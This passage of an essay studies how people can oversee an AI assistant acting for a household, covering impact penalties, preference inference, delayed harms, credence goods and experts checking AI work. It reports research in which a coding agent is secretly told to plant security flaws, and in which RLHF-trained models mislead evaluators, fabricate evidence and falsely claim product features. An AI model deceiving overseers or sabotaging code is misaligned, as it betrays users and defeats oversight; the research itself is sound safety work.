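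The best reply is the result with random goals. Turner answered Dai that an agent can have a sensible notion of low impact while assuming almost nothing about the true utility function, because an action that badly damages one goal usually changes the prospects for many others. For example, smashing equipment in a factory interferes with nearly anything one might want to do there. Turner accepted that some complex values would probably still suffer, but thought the loss would mostly be negligible.

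This answers Dai for large physical disruptions, which interfere with many goals at once. It is less convincing for losses that are physically small and matter to one person for a particular reason. Digging up the drive would affect far more random goals than ending Hale's visits, but the Brandts might mind it less. Random goals are also limited to things that the agent's model represents. In a grid world, the designers have already included the vase, the crate and the person. If the assistant's model of the household includes contractors, prices and damp but not whom Karl talks to, no goal defined on that model will protect those conversations. The designers therefore still need a good idea of what might matter, even if the assistant doesn't need to know what does. Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning from human feedback which states deserve more weight, which again requires value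 inference.

### Inferring what people left unsaid

Penalties can also block changes that people want. Shah and colleagues tested this with a toy train that stops unless somebody replaces its battery. When the stated task did not mention the train, an agent using relative reachability let it stop, because using up a battery counted as a side effect.

Their alternative was to look for evidence of what people want in the state in which they left the world. If a vase is standing unbroken in a room that Alice has been walking through, she has probably been stepping around it. The procedure considers a possible set of preferences, θ, and asks how likely Alice would have been to produce the present state, s₀, if she had held them. Since the robot did not see what she did, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led here:

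p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history ending in s₀ | θ).

It then finds the preferences θ that make the present state most likely, and adds them to the stated task with an adjustable weight. In the train test, one battery was missing and the train was running. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and replaced the battery.

The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so its condition was no evidence of her preferences, and the robot walked through it. Shah and colleagues also gave their robot a correct model of how the world works and a hand-written list of relevant features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the list with learned features and reproduced particular skills in simulated robots from a single observed state. A household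 is harder because it contains both things people have preserved and things they have neglected. A pear tree pruned for fifty years is good evidence that somebody cares about it, but the Brandts' old wiring has also survived for decades without anybody wanting to keep it.

*Inverse reward design* applies similar reasoning to the instruction itself. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the stated goal as evidence about what the designer wants, and interpret it in the light of the situations the designer had in mind. A possible true goal, w, is plausible to the extent that the behaviour the stated goal produces in those situations would also be good according to w. If φ̃ describes that behaviour, then

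P(w | stated goal) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w) × P(w).

P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand, β is how competent the robot takes the designer to be, and Z(w) corrects for goals that would score highly no matter what the designer wrote.

In the main example, a designer builds a robot for grass and dirt paths and never thinks of lava. A goal that forbids lava and a goal that ignores it would produce the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so the stated goal doesn't show which one the designer intended. If the robot then meets lava, it is uncertain whether crossing is acceptable, and a cautious planner goes around. The Brandts' assistant could likewise reason that when the Brandts said "keep the bills down", they were thinking about tariffs and quotes, not about whether to drop Hale.

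But the method assumes that the stated goal was right for the situations the designer had in mind, so, as Krakovna and colleagues note, it gives no protection when the goal was wrong there. Suppose Ruth and Tomas had pictured the assistant choosing among local roofers but had not thought about Karl. The assistant would assume their stated goal was right for that choice, and would take the omission as a sign that Karl's company did not matter.

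### Adjusting caution as an agent works

The degree of caution in these methods is a number that somebody has to choose. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to language-model agents and had the number adjust itself. The agent proposes several actions and scores their usefulness, U. A group of overseers, which may be smaller and weaker models, also score each action. The penalty, Δ, is the total difference between their scores for an action and their scores for a safe default, such as doing nothing. The system chooses the action with the highest U − λΔ, observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and updates its caution:

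new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the rate of harm that the user will tolerate and η is the step size. Caution rises after a harmful action and falls slightly after a harmless one. Overman and Bayati proved that, under mild conditions, the average loss after t steps exceeds α by at most a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

They tested the system on 300 software repairs, after secretly telling a coding agent to plant a security flaw in about half of its most thorough solutions. Without oversight, the system deployed a flawed solution 55% of the time. With a target of 5%, it did so 5.0% of the time, but the share of problems solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%, not much above the 12.0% achieved by always taking the safe default. Performance fell less in a text-based adventure game with moral choices. With a target of 10%, violations occurred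 on 10.9% of steps, compared with 21.5% with no restraint, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49.

The method removes the guesswork from setting λ, but it depends on somebody observing the loss. Overman and Bayati showed that random noise and limited delays do little damage to their guarantee. Unnoticed side effects, however, bias the loss in one direction, because they always register as zero, and every zero makes the system less cautious. With the step size from the game and a 5% target, 100 unnoticed harms in a row would lower λ by 0.5, compared with its average peak of 0.82 in that game. If a principal noticed only 30% of harms, as in the invented example of the four stages, the rule would hold noticed harms to 5% of decisions while the true rate could reach about 17%. The guarantee sets no limit on harm to something like Karl's company, which nobody observes.

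### What users report about noticing failures

The only broad evidence on how serious and noticeable delegation failures are comes from users' opinions. For their October 2026 taxonomy, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI and coding agents. They identified 4,367 posts that described an agent handling delegated work in a way the user had not expected, and sorted the failures into 23 categories. "Unsanctioned scope expansion", in which an agent acts on things outside its task, often involves side effects and made up 7.5% of the reported failures. None of the categories quite fits an agent that stays within its task but damages something nobody had mentioned, perhaps because users rarely notice such damage.

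The researchers then asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to read short scenarios and rate how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Each category had 14 to 17 raters. The failures rated most serious, such as bypassing security controls, also tended to be the ones people thought they would be least likely to notice. Across the 23 categories, the Spearman correlation between severity and noticeability was −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking.

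The users rated scenarios that described each failure to them, so their ratings don't measure whether they would have detected it themselves. The correlation could also arise because people judge a failure to be worse when they imagine it going unnoticed. Participants who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as easier to notice than did those who only found it plausible. This could be because the second group had encountered less noticeable cases without realizing it.

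## Harms that appear long after the decision

In May the assistant cancels the yearly clearing of the Brandts' gutters, which costs £140. It knows that neglected gutters eventually damage walls, but it believes the family would rather save money now than protect the house for later. Ruth and Tomas actually hope to stay there until they retire, and would have paid without hesitation. The gutters block in the autumn, and over the winter water runs down the back wall and rots the ends of two floor joists. Sixteen months after the decision, Tomas feels the floor give under his foot, and a surveyor takes two more months to find the cause.

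*Feedback latency* is the time between a decision and the first sign that would let the principal tell it was wrong. Here it is 18 months: ten before any damage occurred, six more before somebody noticed it, and two more before somebody traced it to the cancelled job. With more frequent inspections, somebody would notice the damage sooner, and with good records, somebody would trace it faster. Neither would shorten the first ten months, when the joists were still sound. An inspector could examine the decision itself during that time, but would have to recognise it as bad without seeing its results.

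How much a delay matters depends on what the assistant does in the meantime. At 40 decisions a week, it makes 3,120 decisions in 18 months (40 × 78), all with the same wrong belief about how the Brandts weigh the present against the future. The belief doesn't affect most of them, such as paying the water bill. But if it changes one decision in twenty, the assistant makes 156 bad decisions, such as choosing a cheaper paint or a shorter guarantee on the boiler. Correcting the belief prevents new ones, but damage from the most recent could take another 18 months to appear. Some of the damage, like the rot, is irreversible. An assistant that worked twice as fast would make twice as many bad decisions before the same warning.

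### Tracing a cancer to a drug taken before birth

For some thirty years, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage, and the harm it caused took decades to trace. *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab* gives an estimate of 2 to 4 million pregnant women treated with DES or similar drugs. The doctors understood what their patients wanted, so their error was factual, but harms from value-inference errors are hard to trace for the same reasons.

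Between 1966 and 1969 Arthur Herbst, a gynaecologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, and his colleagues saw several young women with a rare vaginal cancer. Before 1966 the hospital had never recorded vaginal cancer in a woman under 50. According to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*, one patient's mother mentioned that she had taken DES while pregnant and wondered whether it was connected to the illness.

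In *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina* (1971), Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer tested the idea with eight patients. For each patient, they found four women without the cancer who were born at the same hospital within five days of her. They asked all 40 mothers about their pregnancies, including drugs, bleeding, earlier miscarriages, smoking and X-rays. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, compared with at most one of the other 32. The odds of this happening by chance were less than one in 100,000.

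Bleeding and earlier miscarriages were also more common among the patients' mothers. Doctors gave DES to women with these problems, so either problem could have been the real cause. *Exposure to female hormone drugs during pregnancy* argues that only a clinical trial can properly separate the effect of a treatment from the effect of the reason for giving it. Herbst and colleagues noted that another Boston hospital had treated 675 patients with DES and that its records showed only one case of the cancer. They still advised against giving DES to pregnant women, and the US Food and Drug Administration banned that use the same year. Later studies confirmed the link, and in *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, White, Weir and colleagues (2022) were still measuring how the risk changed as the daughters aged.

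About 1 in 750 exposed daughters developed the cancer, so a doctor whose DES patients had 100 daughters had roughly a seven in eight chance of never causing a case. Investigators found the link because the disease was otherwise almost unknown and several cases appeared at one hospital. If DES had instead slightly raised the rate of a common illness, Herbst would have had no cluster to explain.

### Why harms in a household are harder to trace

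The rot in the Brandts' house, like a damp patch in Jonas's bedroom, could have several causes, such as old brickwork, and they have no identical house with clear gutters to compare it with. The assistant has a similar problem, which *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) calls selective feedback. An assistant can see how people respond when it steps in, but not whether they needed help when it stayed silent.

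A company that ran the same assistant in a million homes could compare the homes, much as Herbst compared mothers, and might well discover that its assistants skimp on maintenance everywhere. It would find it much harder to detect an error only about what the Brandts want.

Software can do some of the tracing. *RELACE* (2026) estimates how much each of an agent's actions contributed to the outcome by comparing how likely the agent was to take that action with and without knowledge of how the task ended. *HINT-SD* (2026) identifies the step that caused a failure and attaches the feedback there. Both methods work within a task that has a complete record and a definite end. With the Brandts, a good log might cut the two months of tracing to a day if one of the assistant's own actions was the cause, but it would contain no information about the brickwork.

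Even a principal who works out what went wrong may never tell the assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, found users who had sent messages drafted by the AI and then regretted it. The researchers could count only regrets that users expressed in the same conversation, so they treated their figure as a lower bound.

The principal's habits also change while the harm develops. Tomas used to check the gutters after every storm but stopped when the assistant started managing the house, so he notices the damage later than he once would have. Comparing the house before and after the assistant arrived would also mix the effects of its decisions with those of his new habits.

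A dispute about colonoscopy shows how difficult such comparisons are. Experienced doctors working without AI assistance found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before their hospitals introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost some skill, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists reasons for doubt. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only 19 doctors, and their detection of advanced growths did not significantly decline. If specialists with hospital records can't settle the cause, a patient whose cancer appeared years later probably couldn't either.

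### Delayed effects on skill and wellbeing

Randomised experiments provide the missing comparison, though usually over short periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an AI assistant while they solved fraction problems, then removed it without warning and set three more. In the larger fraction experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, but they chose to use the assistant that way, so they may already have differed from the others. The session took about 15 minutes, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that results like these do not establish a lasting loss of skill.

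Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran a longer experiment with 1,364 people (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). For three weeks, participants discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that affirmed their views, a neutral AI or a challenging one, while a control group used none. People with the affirming AI consistently felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than the other AI users did. But they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, but no one could have detected it from their ratings of the conversations.

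Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the chatbot service Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and linked sustained use for companionship to lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey. Participants were also not randomly assigned to use the service, so unhappiness may have led to the use rather than resulted from it. In a month-long study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with its users improved their mood at first, but the improvement shrank over repeated sessions and longer-term wellbeing did not improve.

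### Rating advice before and after its consequences

Many AI assistants learn partly from people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters usually judge an answer soon after reading it, so they have to predict how well it would work out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *RLHS* that the answer can influence this prediction, so a chatbot can earn high ratings by making people too optimistic. They proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which a language model simulates what the user would do next and what would result. The rater sees this outcome before rating the answer.

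The main test was an online shop. A customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot, but not the customer, could see the details of three products. Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. A larger language model played the customers and raters and simulated the outcomes.

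One chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' true utility averaged −0.71. Chatbots trained this way claimed that products had features they lacked. Training with simulated consequences resulted in lower satisfaction, at 0.41, but higher true utility, at 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in each way. The participants rated the service, learned whether what they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again.

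| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' first ratings hardly differed, so nobody could have used them to tell which one gave better advice. But participants were told what to want and learned the outcome within minutes. The experiment tested whether hindsight discourages misleading claims, which an honest assistant would not make anyway, but not whether hindsight corrects an honest assistant's mistaken belief about someone's values.

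Liang and colleagues also proved a result about how far ahead a rater needs to see. If a rater compares two policies using only the first N steps of their consequences, the error in the comparison is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards in a single step, and γ is the weight a person gives to each step relative to the one before. The limit shrinks exponentially, but slowly for someone who cares about the future. Suppose each step is a month and γ is 0.99. After 18 months the limit is still 0.99¹⁹, or 83%, of the largest possible difference between two policies. It takes nearly 25 years to fall to 5%. This is a worst case, but the worst case is one in which all the harm comes late.

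Later research has used real delays. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension that prompted them to rate an AI's answer, then to rate it again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Participants rated 71 conversations twice. Their trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant, relying on the AI, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy before one of them explained that it had been repealed. The sample is tiny, and the extension could only follow up on advice when a related email arrived.

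*Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (2026) tested an agent that handled refunds and received only about half of its feedback, after a delay. When the agent started with outdated estimates of risk, the feedback reduced its losses by 38.5%. When the estimates were already right, the feedback slightly increased them. The researchers had fixed in advance how bad each kind of mistake was, so the agent was learning about risks, not anyone's values. *ReLiveGym* (2026) replays weeks of real events and lets agents learn from the outcomes of their past commitments after each simulated day, still a very short delay compared with the Brandts' joists.

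### Christiano's worry about rapid feedback

In a 2018 discussion of Stuart Armstrong's essay *The limits of corrigibility*, Paul Christiano suggested that AI's advantage over people might be greatest on tasks with rapid feedback. He related this to the two AI problems he considered most serious outside alignment: AI could give people destructive technologies without making them better at coordinating, and it could help them build more AI without speeding up work on aligning it. He thought moral and philosophical competence was also related to this uneven advantage.

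The Brandts' assistant learns within a month whether a new electricity tariff saved money, so in ten years it can learn from 120 results. If it has to choose between the education fund and family holidays, it may wait ten years for a single result, and the family may disagree about what that result shows. Ethical questions can be harder still. Karl might be safer in a care home but prefer to stay in his own room. The Brandts can later see what happened to him, but they will still need a standard for judging how much risk he should have been free to take.

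Current training methods probably make the imbalance worse. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' wellbeing, argues that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes and rely on ratings from single sessions because these are cheap to collect.

Wei Dai challenged Christiano with the case of an honest AI whose understanding of moral philosophy was slightly biased. Its user could ask many questions, get truthful answers and still become convinced of a mistaken value without noticing anything wrong. Dai feared that small errors of this kind could compound. Christiano replied that an aligned AI could follow the same reasoning and avoid irreversible commitments, as a careful person would. He also thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling and religion over the last few centuries had done more than AI will to change people's values in ways they would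 not endorse.

Dai doubted that caution about values would work if everything else was moving fast, and the Brandts' case supports him. Their assistant could put off every question about what sort of old age Karl should have, but its 40 quick decisions a week about taxis, heating and visitors would gradually settle those questions anyway.

### Ways to shorten the wait

A principal can give the assistant only a few tasks at first and add more if nothing goes wrong, but this tests the assistant only if the harm appears before the trial ends. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the assistant has a harmful false belief about the Brandts and, if it has one, a 20% chance that a three-month trial would reveal it. After a clean trial, the chance that it has the belief is 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7), or about 26%. If the harm always takes 18 months to appear, a clean trial leaves the chance at 30%.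 Staged use still limits the damage, since an assistant that makes four decisions a week would make only 312 in those 18 months.

*Are the Effects of DES Over?* reports that a study had shown by 1953 that DES did not prevent miscarriages. A trial that looked only at pregnancies could not have revealed a cancer that appeared in the daughters many years later, but it did show that the drug had no benefit to justify any risk. *Like mother, like daughter, like granddaughter* describes how doctors overlooked the finding. A trial of the Brandts' assistant would be less help, because cancelling the gutter work does save money immediately.

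The Brandts could also watch for an early indicator of a late harm. A damp meter in the back wall would have given a warning in the first autumn. An indicator works only if it changes before the harm appears and reliably predicts it. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the most obvious indicators failed because people's ratings of their conversations pointed the wrong way and the time they spent with others hardly changed. In the colonoscopy study, two reasonable indicators, all adenomas and advanced growths, gave different results. If an assistant chooses the indicator and has a wrong idea of what the family cares about, it may choose one that tracks the wrong thing.

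Simulating the consequences avoids the wait, but the results depend on the simulator. Liang and colleagues found that the simulator can be fairly crude. When they used the assistant's own small model to simulate outcomes, true utility was 0.12, not far below the 0.18 with the larger one. They argue that the simulator's mistakes are independent of what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot isn't rewarded for raising false hopes. This protects people from persuasion but doesn't supply missing information, since a simulation built on a model without Karl's conversations will leave them out too.

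The gutters are a more promising case for simulation, because the assistant had its facts right and was wrong only about what the Brandts wanted. A simulation would have shown the rotten joists, and Ruth would have objected immediately. But she would have to judge it herself. Liang and colleagues used a language model in place of the human rater during training, but if the assistant consulted its own model of Ruth, that model would contain the same wrong belief. Ruth has only ten minutes a week, or 15 seconds for each of the assistant's 40 decisions.

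## Results that only an expert could judge

Some results mean little to Ruth however long she looks at them. In March an electrician tests the wiring and finds that the cable in Karl's room is the oldest in the house. The electrician offers to replace the fuse box for £600, or the fuse box and the cable for £1,400, and puts the chance of a fire in that room at 1 in 1,000 a year with the old cable and 1 in 10,000 with a new one. These figures are correct, and the assistant accepts them. It concludes that the family would rather keep the extra £800, and orders only the fuse box. This is a value-inference error, because Karl is slow on his feet and alone in the house most weekdays, and Ruth and Tomas would have paid for the cable at once if they had understood the choice.

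The Sunday summary truthfully reports a new fuse box, no change to the cable in the back room and a bill of £600. The lights work, and even with the old cable there is a 99% chance of ten years without a fire (0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99). Ruth and Tomas know how much Karl's safety matters to them, but not that the assistant has given up some of it to save £800. An electrician who read the summary would see that, but could not recognise it as an error without also knowing how much Karl's safety matters to the Brandts.

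### Services that buyers take on trust

The buyer of a *credence good* may be unable to judge its quality even after buying it, and has to take it on trust. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, with repair services as a typical example. In contrast, a shopper can judge clothes by inspecting them and wine by drinking it, two examples that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter use in *The Economics of Credence Goods*.

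Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a car with either a minor or a major fault. A cheap repair fixes only the minor fault, while an expensive repair fixes either. In three of the four combinations of fault and repair, the car works afterwards and the owner can't tell whether it got the right repair. The owner learns something only when a major fault gets the cheap repair and the car still doesn't run. A dishonest garage can exploit this by doing an expensive repair the car doesn't need, or by doing the cheap one and charging for the expensive one.

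There is some evidence that experts do exploit it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. They also cite a US Department of Transportation survey, which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. The Brandts are in a worse position than the car's owner, because their lights will work even if the job is too cheap.

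### Remedies for cheating and for honest mistakes

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, prices alone can keep experts honest only if customers are alike and stay with whichever expert diagnoses the problem. There must also be either *liability*, which obliges the expert to solve the problem, or *verifiability*, which means customers can see and prove which repair they received.

Suppose customers can verify which repair was done, and that a cheap repair costs the garage £100 and an expensive one £1,000. At prices of £150 and £1,300, the garage earns £50 or £300, so it has a reason to sell everyone the expensive repair. At £150 and £1,050, it earns £50 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong one. Customers in the model know the garage's costs, so they can work out its incentives from its prices and go where the margins are equal. If the garage is liable for fixing the car but customers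 can't verify which repair it did, a single price for every repair has the same effect, since the garage gains nothing by exaggerating the fault. With neither protection, the garage always does the cheap repair and charges for the expensive one. If customers don't value a working car enough to take that risk, the market disappears.

Real protections are weaker than this. A badly repaired machine may run for a while and then fail for some other reason, and patients can't easily prove to a court that they are still in pain. A car owner who asks to see the old part may not be able to tell an oil filter from an air filter.

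All of these remedies work by changing what the expert has to gain. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside differences in ability, and the experts in their model diagnose faultlessly and know how much a working car is worth to the customer, so nothing can go wrong in the model once the experts have no reason to cheat. The Brandts' assistant chose the wrong job even though it had nothing to gain from either.

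Liability would still help the Brandts somewhat, because the company that supplies the assistant would have a reason to prevent bad decisions if it had to compensate families for them. But Ruth would first have to notice the decision, and then show what she would have wanted. Verifiability still applies too, since the assistant can keep invoices and photographs of every job. These would prove that the old cable is still in the wall, but Ruth already knows that and doesn't see why it matters.

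Second opinions are more promising. In the market for repairs they deter cheating, because a garage that recommends an expensive job may lose the customer to a rival. Customers then pay for two diagnoses, however. An honest assistant needs no deterrent, but a second adviser might catch its mistake. An independent electrician could explain the fire risk to Ruth and ask her what she thought of it.

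Whether an assistant has a motive to cheat depends on the goals its designers give it. In the simulated market of *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), language models played both the experts and the customers. Under liability, the experts always overcharged unless the researchers had given them a dislike of unequal outcomes. Even experts given a preference for efficiency, which sounds harmless, overcharged, because overcharging moves money between parties without reducing the total. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) uses a similar market, run for 16 rounds, to compare customers who could recognise individual experts from earlier rounds with customers who could not. Its experts received free diagnoses that were always right, so the study can test whether reputation discourages fraud but not whether it exposes sincere mistakes.

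### Choosing between experts

Suppose Ruth asks a second AI about the wiring, and it recommends replacing the cable. She now has two advisers who disagree on a subject she knows little about. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice in this position could be justified in trusting one expert over another. Many of an expert's claims are *esoteric*, meaning that the novice cannot check them from personal knowledge. Goldman discussed five sources of evidence a novice might still use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

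Ruth probably can't tell whether an argument about insulation is sound. She might still notice that one adviser answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman thought that answering them could be a sign of greater expertise. He was warier of quick, smooth replies, which a skilled debater can produce without knowing more. Nearly all language models are fluent, so Ruth can learn even less from their polish. Noticing unanswered objections could still help her, which is part of the idea behind having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

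Interests can distort even sincere advice. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies funded by non-profits and 5% of those funded by drug companies. An intent-aligned assistant has no fees to protect, but it could share a bias with every similar model, such as giving too much weight to saving money. Goldman thought novices would have particular difficulty with a bias that affects a whole field, because the other experts they consult are likely to have it too.

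Agreement between advisers can be weaker evidence than it looks. Let H be some factual claim about the wiring, and suppose that advisers X and Y both support it. Ruth should then multiply her odds on H by

[P(X supports H | H) / P(X supports H | not H)] × [P(Y supports H | X supports H, and H) / P(Y supports H | X supports H, and not H)].

The fraction on the right measures what Y's agreement adds. If Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, the fraction is 1 and Y adds nothing. Goldman gives the example of a guru with slavish followers, where the number of followers is no evidence for the guru's views.

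Suppose Ruth starts out 50% confident, and her advisers, X and Y, are each right 80% of the time. X's support raises her confidence to 80%. If Y's mistakes are independent of X's, Y's support raises it to 94%. If Y is a copy of X, her confidence should stay at 80%. If Y agrees with X 90% of the time when X is right and 80% of the time when X is wrong, her confidence should rise only to 82%.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could assume experts' opinions were independent unless there was evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because experts in one field often learn from the same people. His reply applies at least as well to AI models trained on much the same text and with much the same methods.

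Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treated them as a form of agreement, since examiners pass candidates who accept the examiners' own methods and basic beliefs. If one AI model grades another that closely resembles it, a good grade adds little evidence. Disagreement between similar models is still informative. If they recommend different jobs, either one of them has its facts wrong or they have made different assumptions about what the family wants. Ruth may not know which, but she can spend her ten minutes on the point where they differ.

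Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence. A novice can't check an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse when it is made, but can see on the day whether it was right. A novice can likewise see that a car runs after a mechanic has repaired it. This evidence is useful even if all the advisers are similar, because it doesn't depend on another adviser's opinion. But it requires a result that the novice can eventually judge, and a credence good may never provide one. The chance of ten years without a fire is 99.0% with the old cable and 99.9% with a new one, so Ruth would learn almost nothing about the decision from ten years without a fire. An excellent record on boilers and tariffs is also poor evidence that the assistant knows how much risk the family will accept for Karl.

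### Programmers checking an agent's code

People with relevant training should do better than Ruth, and the October 2026 coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some idea of how much better. Participants worked through two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect that the required tests missed, and one with a visible failure that they caught. A written brief gave all the requirements, and participants could reopen it at any time. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functionality.

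Expertise evidently helped, but even the advanced programmers missed more than 40% of the silent defects. Beginners succeeded in only about two of twelve attempts, though both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people may not become better overseers simply by delegating more.

| Share of silent-defect tasks in which participants | First round | Second round |
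|---|---|---|
| checked something beyond the required tests | 92% | 91% |
| checked a real risk in the task | 50% | 63% |
| produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| fixed the defect | 28% (10 of 36) | 51% (18 of 35) |

After seeing their first results, participants did not check more often, but they seem to have chosen better things to check and understood the results better. Only the improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant. Ruth has no one who knows the right answers to show her how the assistant's decisions turned out, so the first-round figure is probably closer to ordinary use.

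In the first round, participants were almost as confident when they missed the defect (4.12 on average) as when they fixed it (4.30), and seeing their results did not clearly improve their judgement in the second. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. They also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. But finding a defect creates extra work, so some of the extra time, and perhaps some of the feeling of thoroughness, may be a result of finding the defect rather than a cause.

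Participants fixed far more silent defects right after a visible failure than when a correct task came in between, but Dissanayake and colleagues call this result only suggestive. Across all tasks, participants caught about as many silent defects before a round's visible failure (39%) as after it (40%).

Some participants handed the checking back to the agent. One mostly copied out the instructions and asked it to handle unusual cases, and another asked it to write tests and then ran them. This can work, but an agent that misread a requirement while writing the code may misread it again while testing, and its approval is then little evidence that the code meets the requirement.

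### Training that may make errors more convincing

Dissanayake and colleagues chose the defects in their experiment. In ordinary use, training affects which errors an AI makes, and if people reward whatever looks right to them, training may remove only the errors they notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two models of about seven billion parameters each, tiny by current standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs.

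The question-answering model's reward came from systems that imitated human judgements. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

Training made the outputs more persuasive but hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward system and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained question-answering model fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote.

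The experiment's evidence now looks much weaker. In December 2025 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a review of the experiment's code. They argued that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the three set-ups and reran it, they found no support for the original claims. They acknowledge in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that their own evidence is "not comprehensive".

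When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, the models misled people far less often. The 2024 results therefore show at most that a poor training signal can produce convincing errors, not that standard training usually does. This possibility still matters for an honest assistant, because training rewards whatever evaluators accept, and the assistant could learn persuasive habits without any wish to mislead.

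### What a better experiment would plant

A planted coding defect is an imperfect stand-in for a value-inference error, because the programmers had a written brief to check the code against and the Brandts have none for their own wishes. The defect that participants found least often merged two classes in a timetable when one began just as the other ended. Any competent programmer who read the brief closely and tested that case would have found it. But once Ruth and Tomas understand the choice about the cable, they can recognise the error without any training, and an electrician can't recognise it for them. Detection rates for errors of this kind could therefore be higher or lower than those for code.

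A better experiment would give an agent a wrong belief about what a particular person wants. With an expert's help, researchers would explain a set of household choices to each participant and record what they wanted. The choices might include how large an insurance excess to accept, or whether to choose a cheaper repair with a slightly higher risk of fire. A few weeks later, the agent would make similar choices on the participant's behalf. It would have the facts right and carry out each choice competently, but for some choices the researchers would give it the preferences of another participant who wanted the opposite.

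The same £600 job would then be right for one family and wrong for another, so nobody could detect the error from the job alone. The cases where the job suited the family would show how often people object needlessly. Half the choices could have consequences that anyone would understand, and half could have consequences that take technical knowledge to understand. Comparing them would show how much detection depends on understanding the result, and how much on stopping to think about what one wants. An expert could also explain the facts to some participants without recommending anything.

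The experiment would need more people than the coding study had. Researchers would need about 93 independent observations in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 30% detection rate from a 50% one at the usual 5% significance level. The early interviews could also distort the results, since people who have just discussed the risk of fire are more likely to think of it later. To measure this effect, the researchers could assign choices at random for half the participants and wait until the end to explain the options and ask for their preferences.

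## Acceptable results when a better option existed

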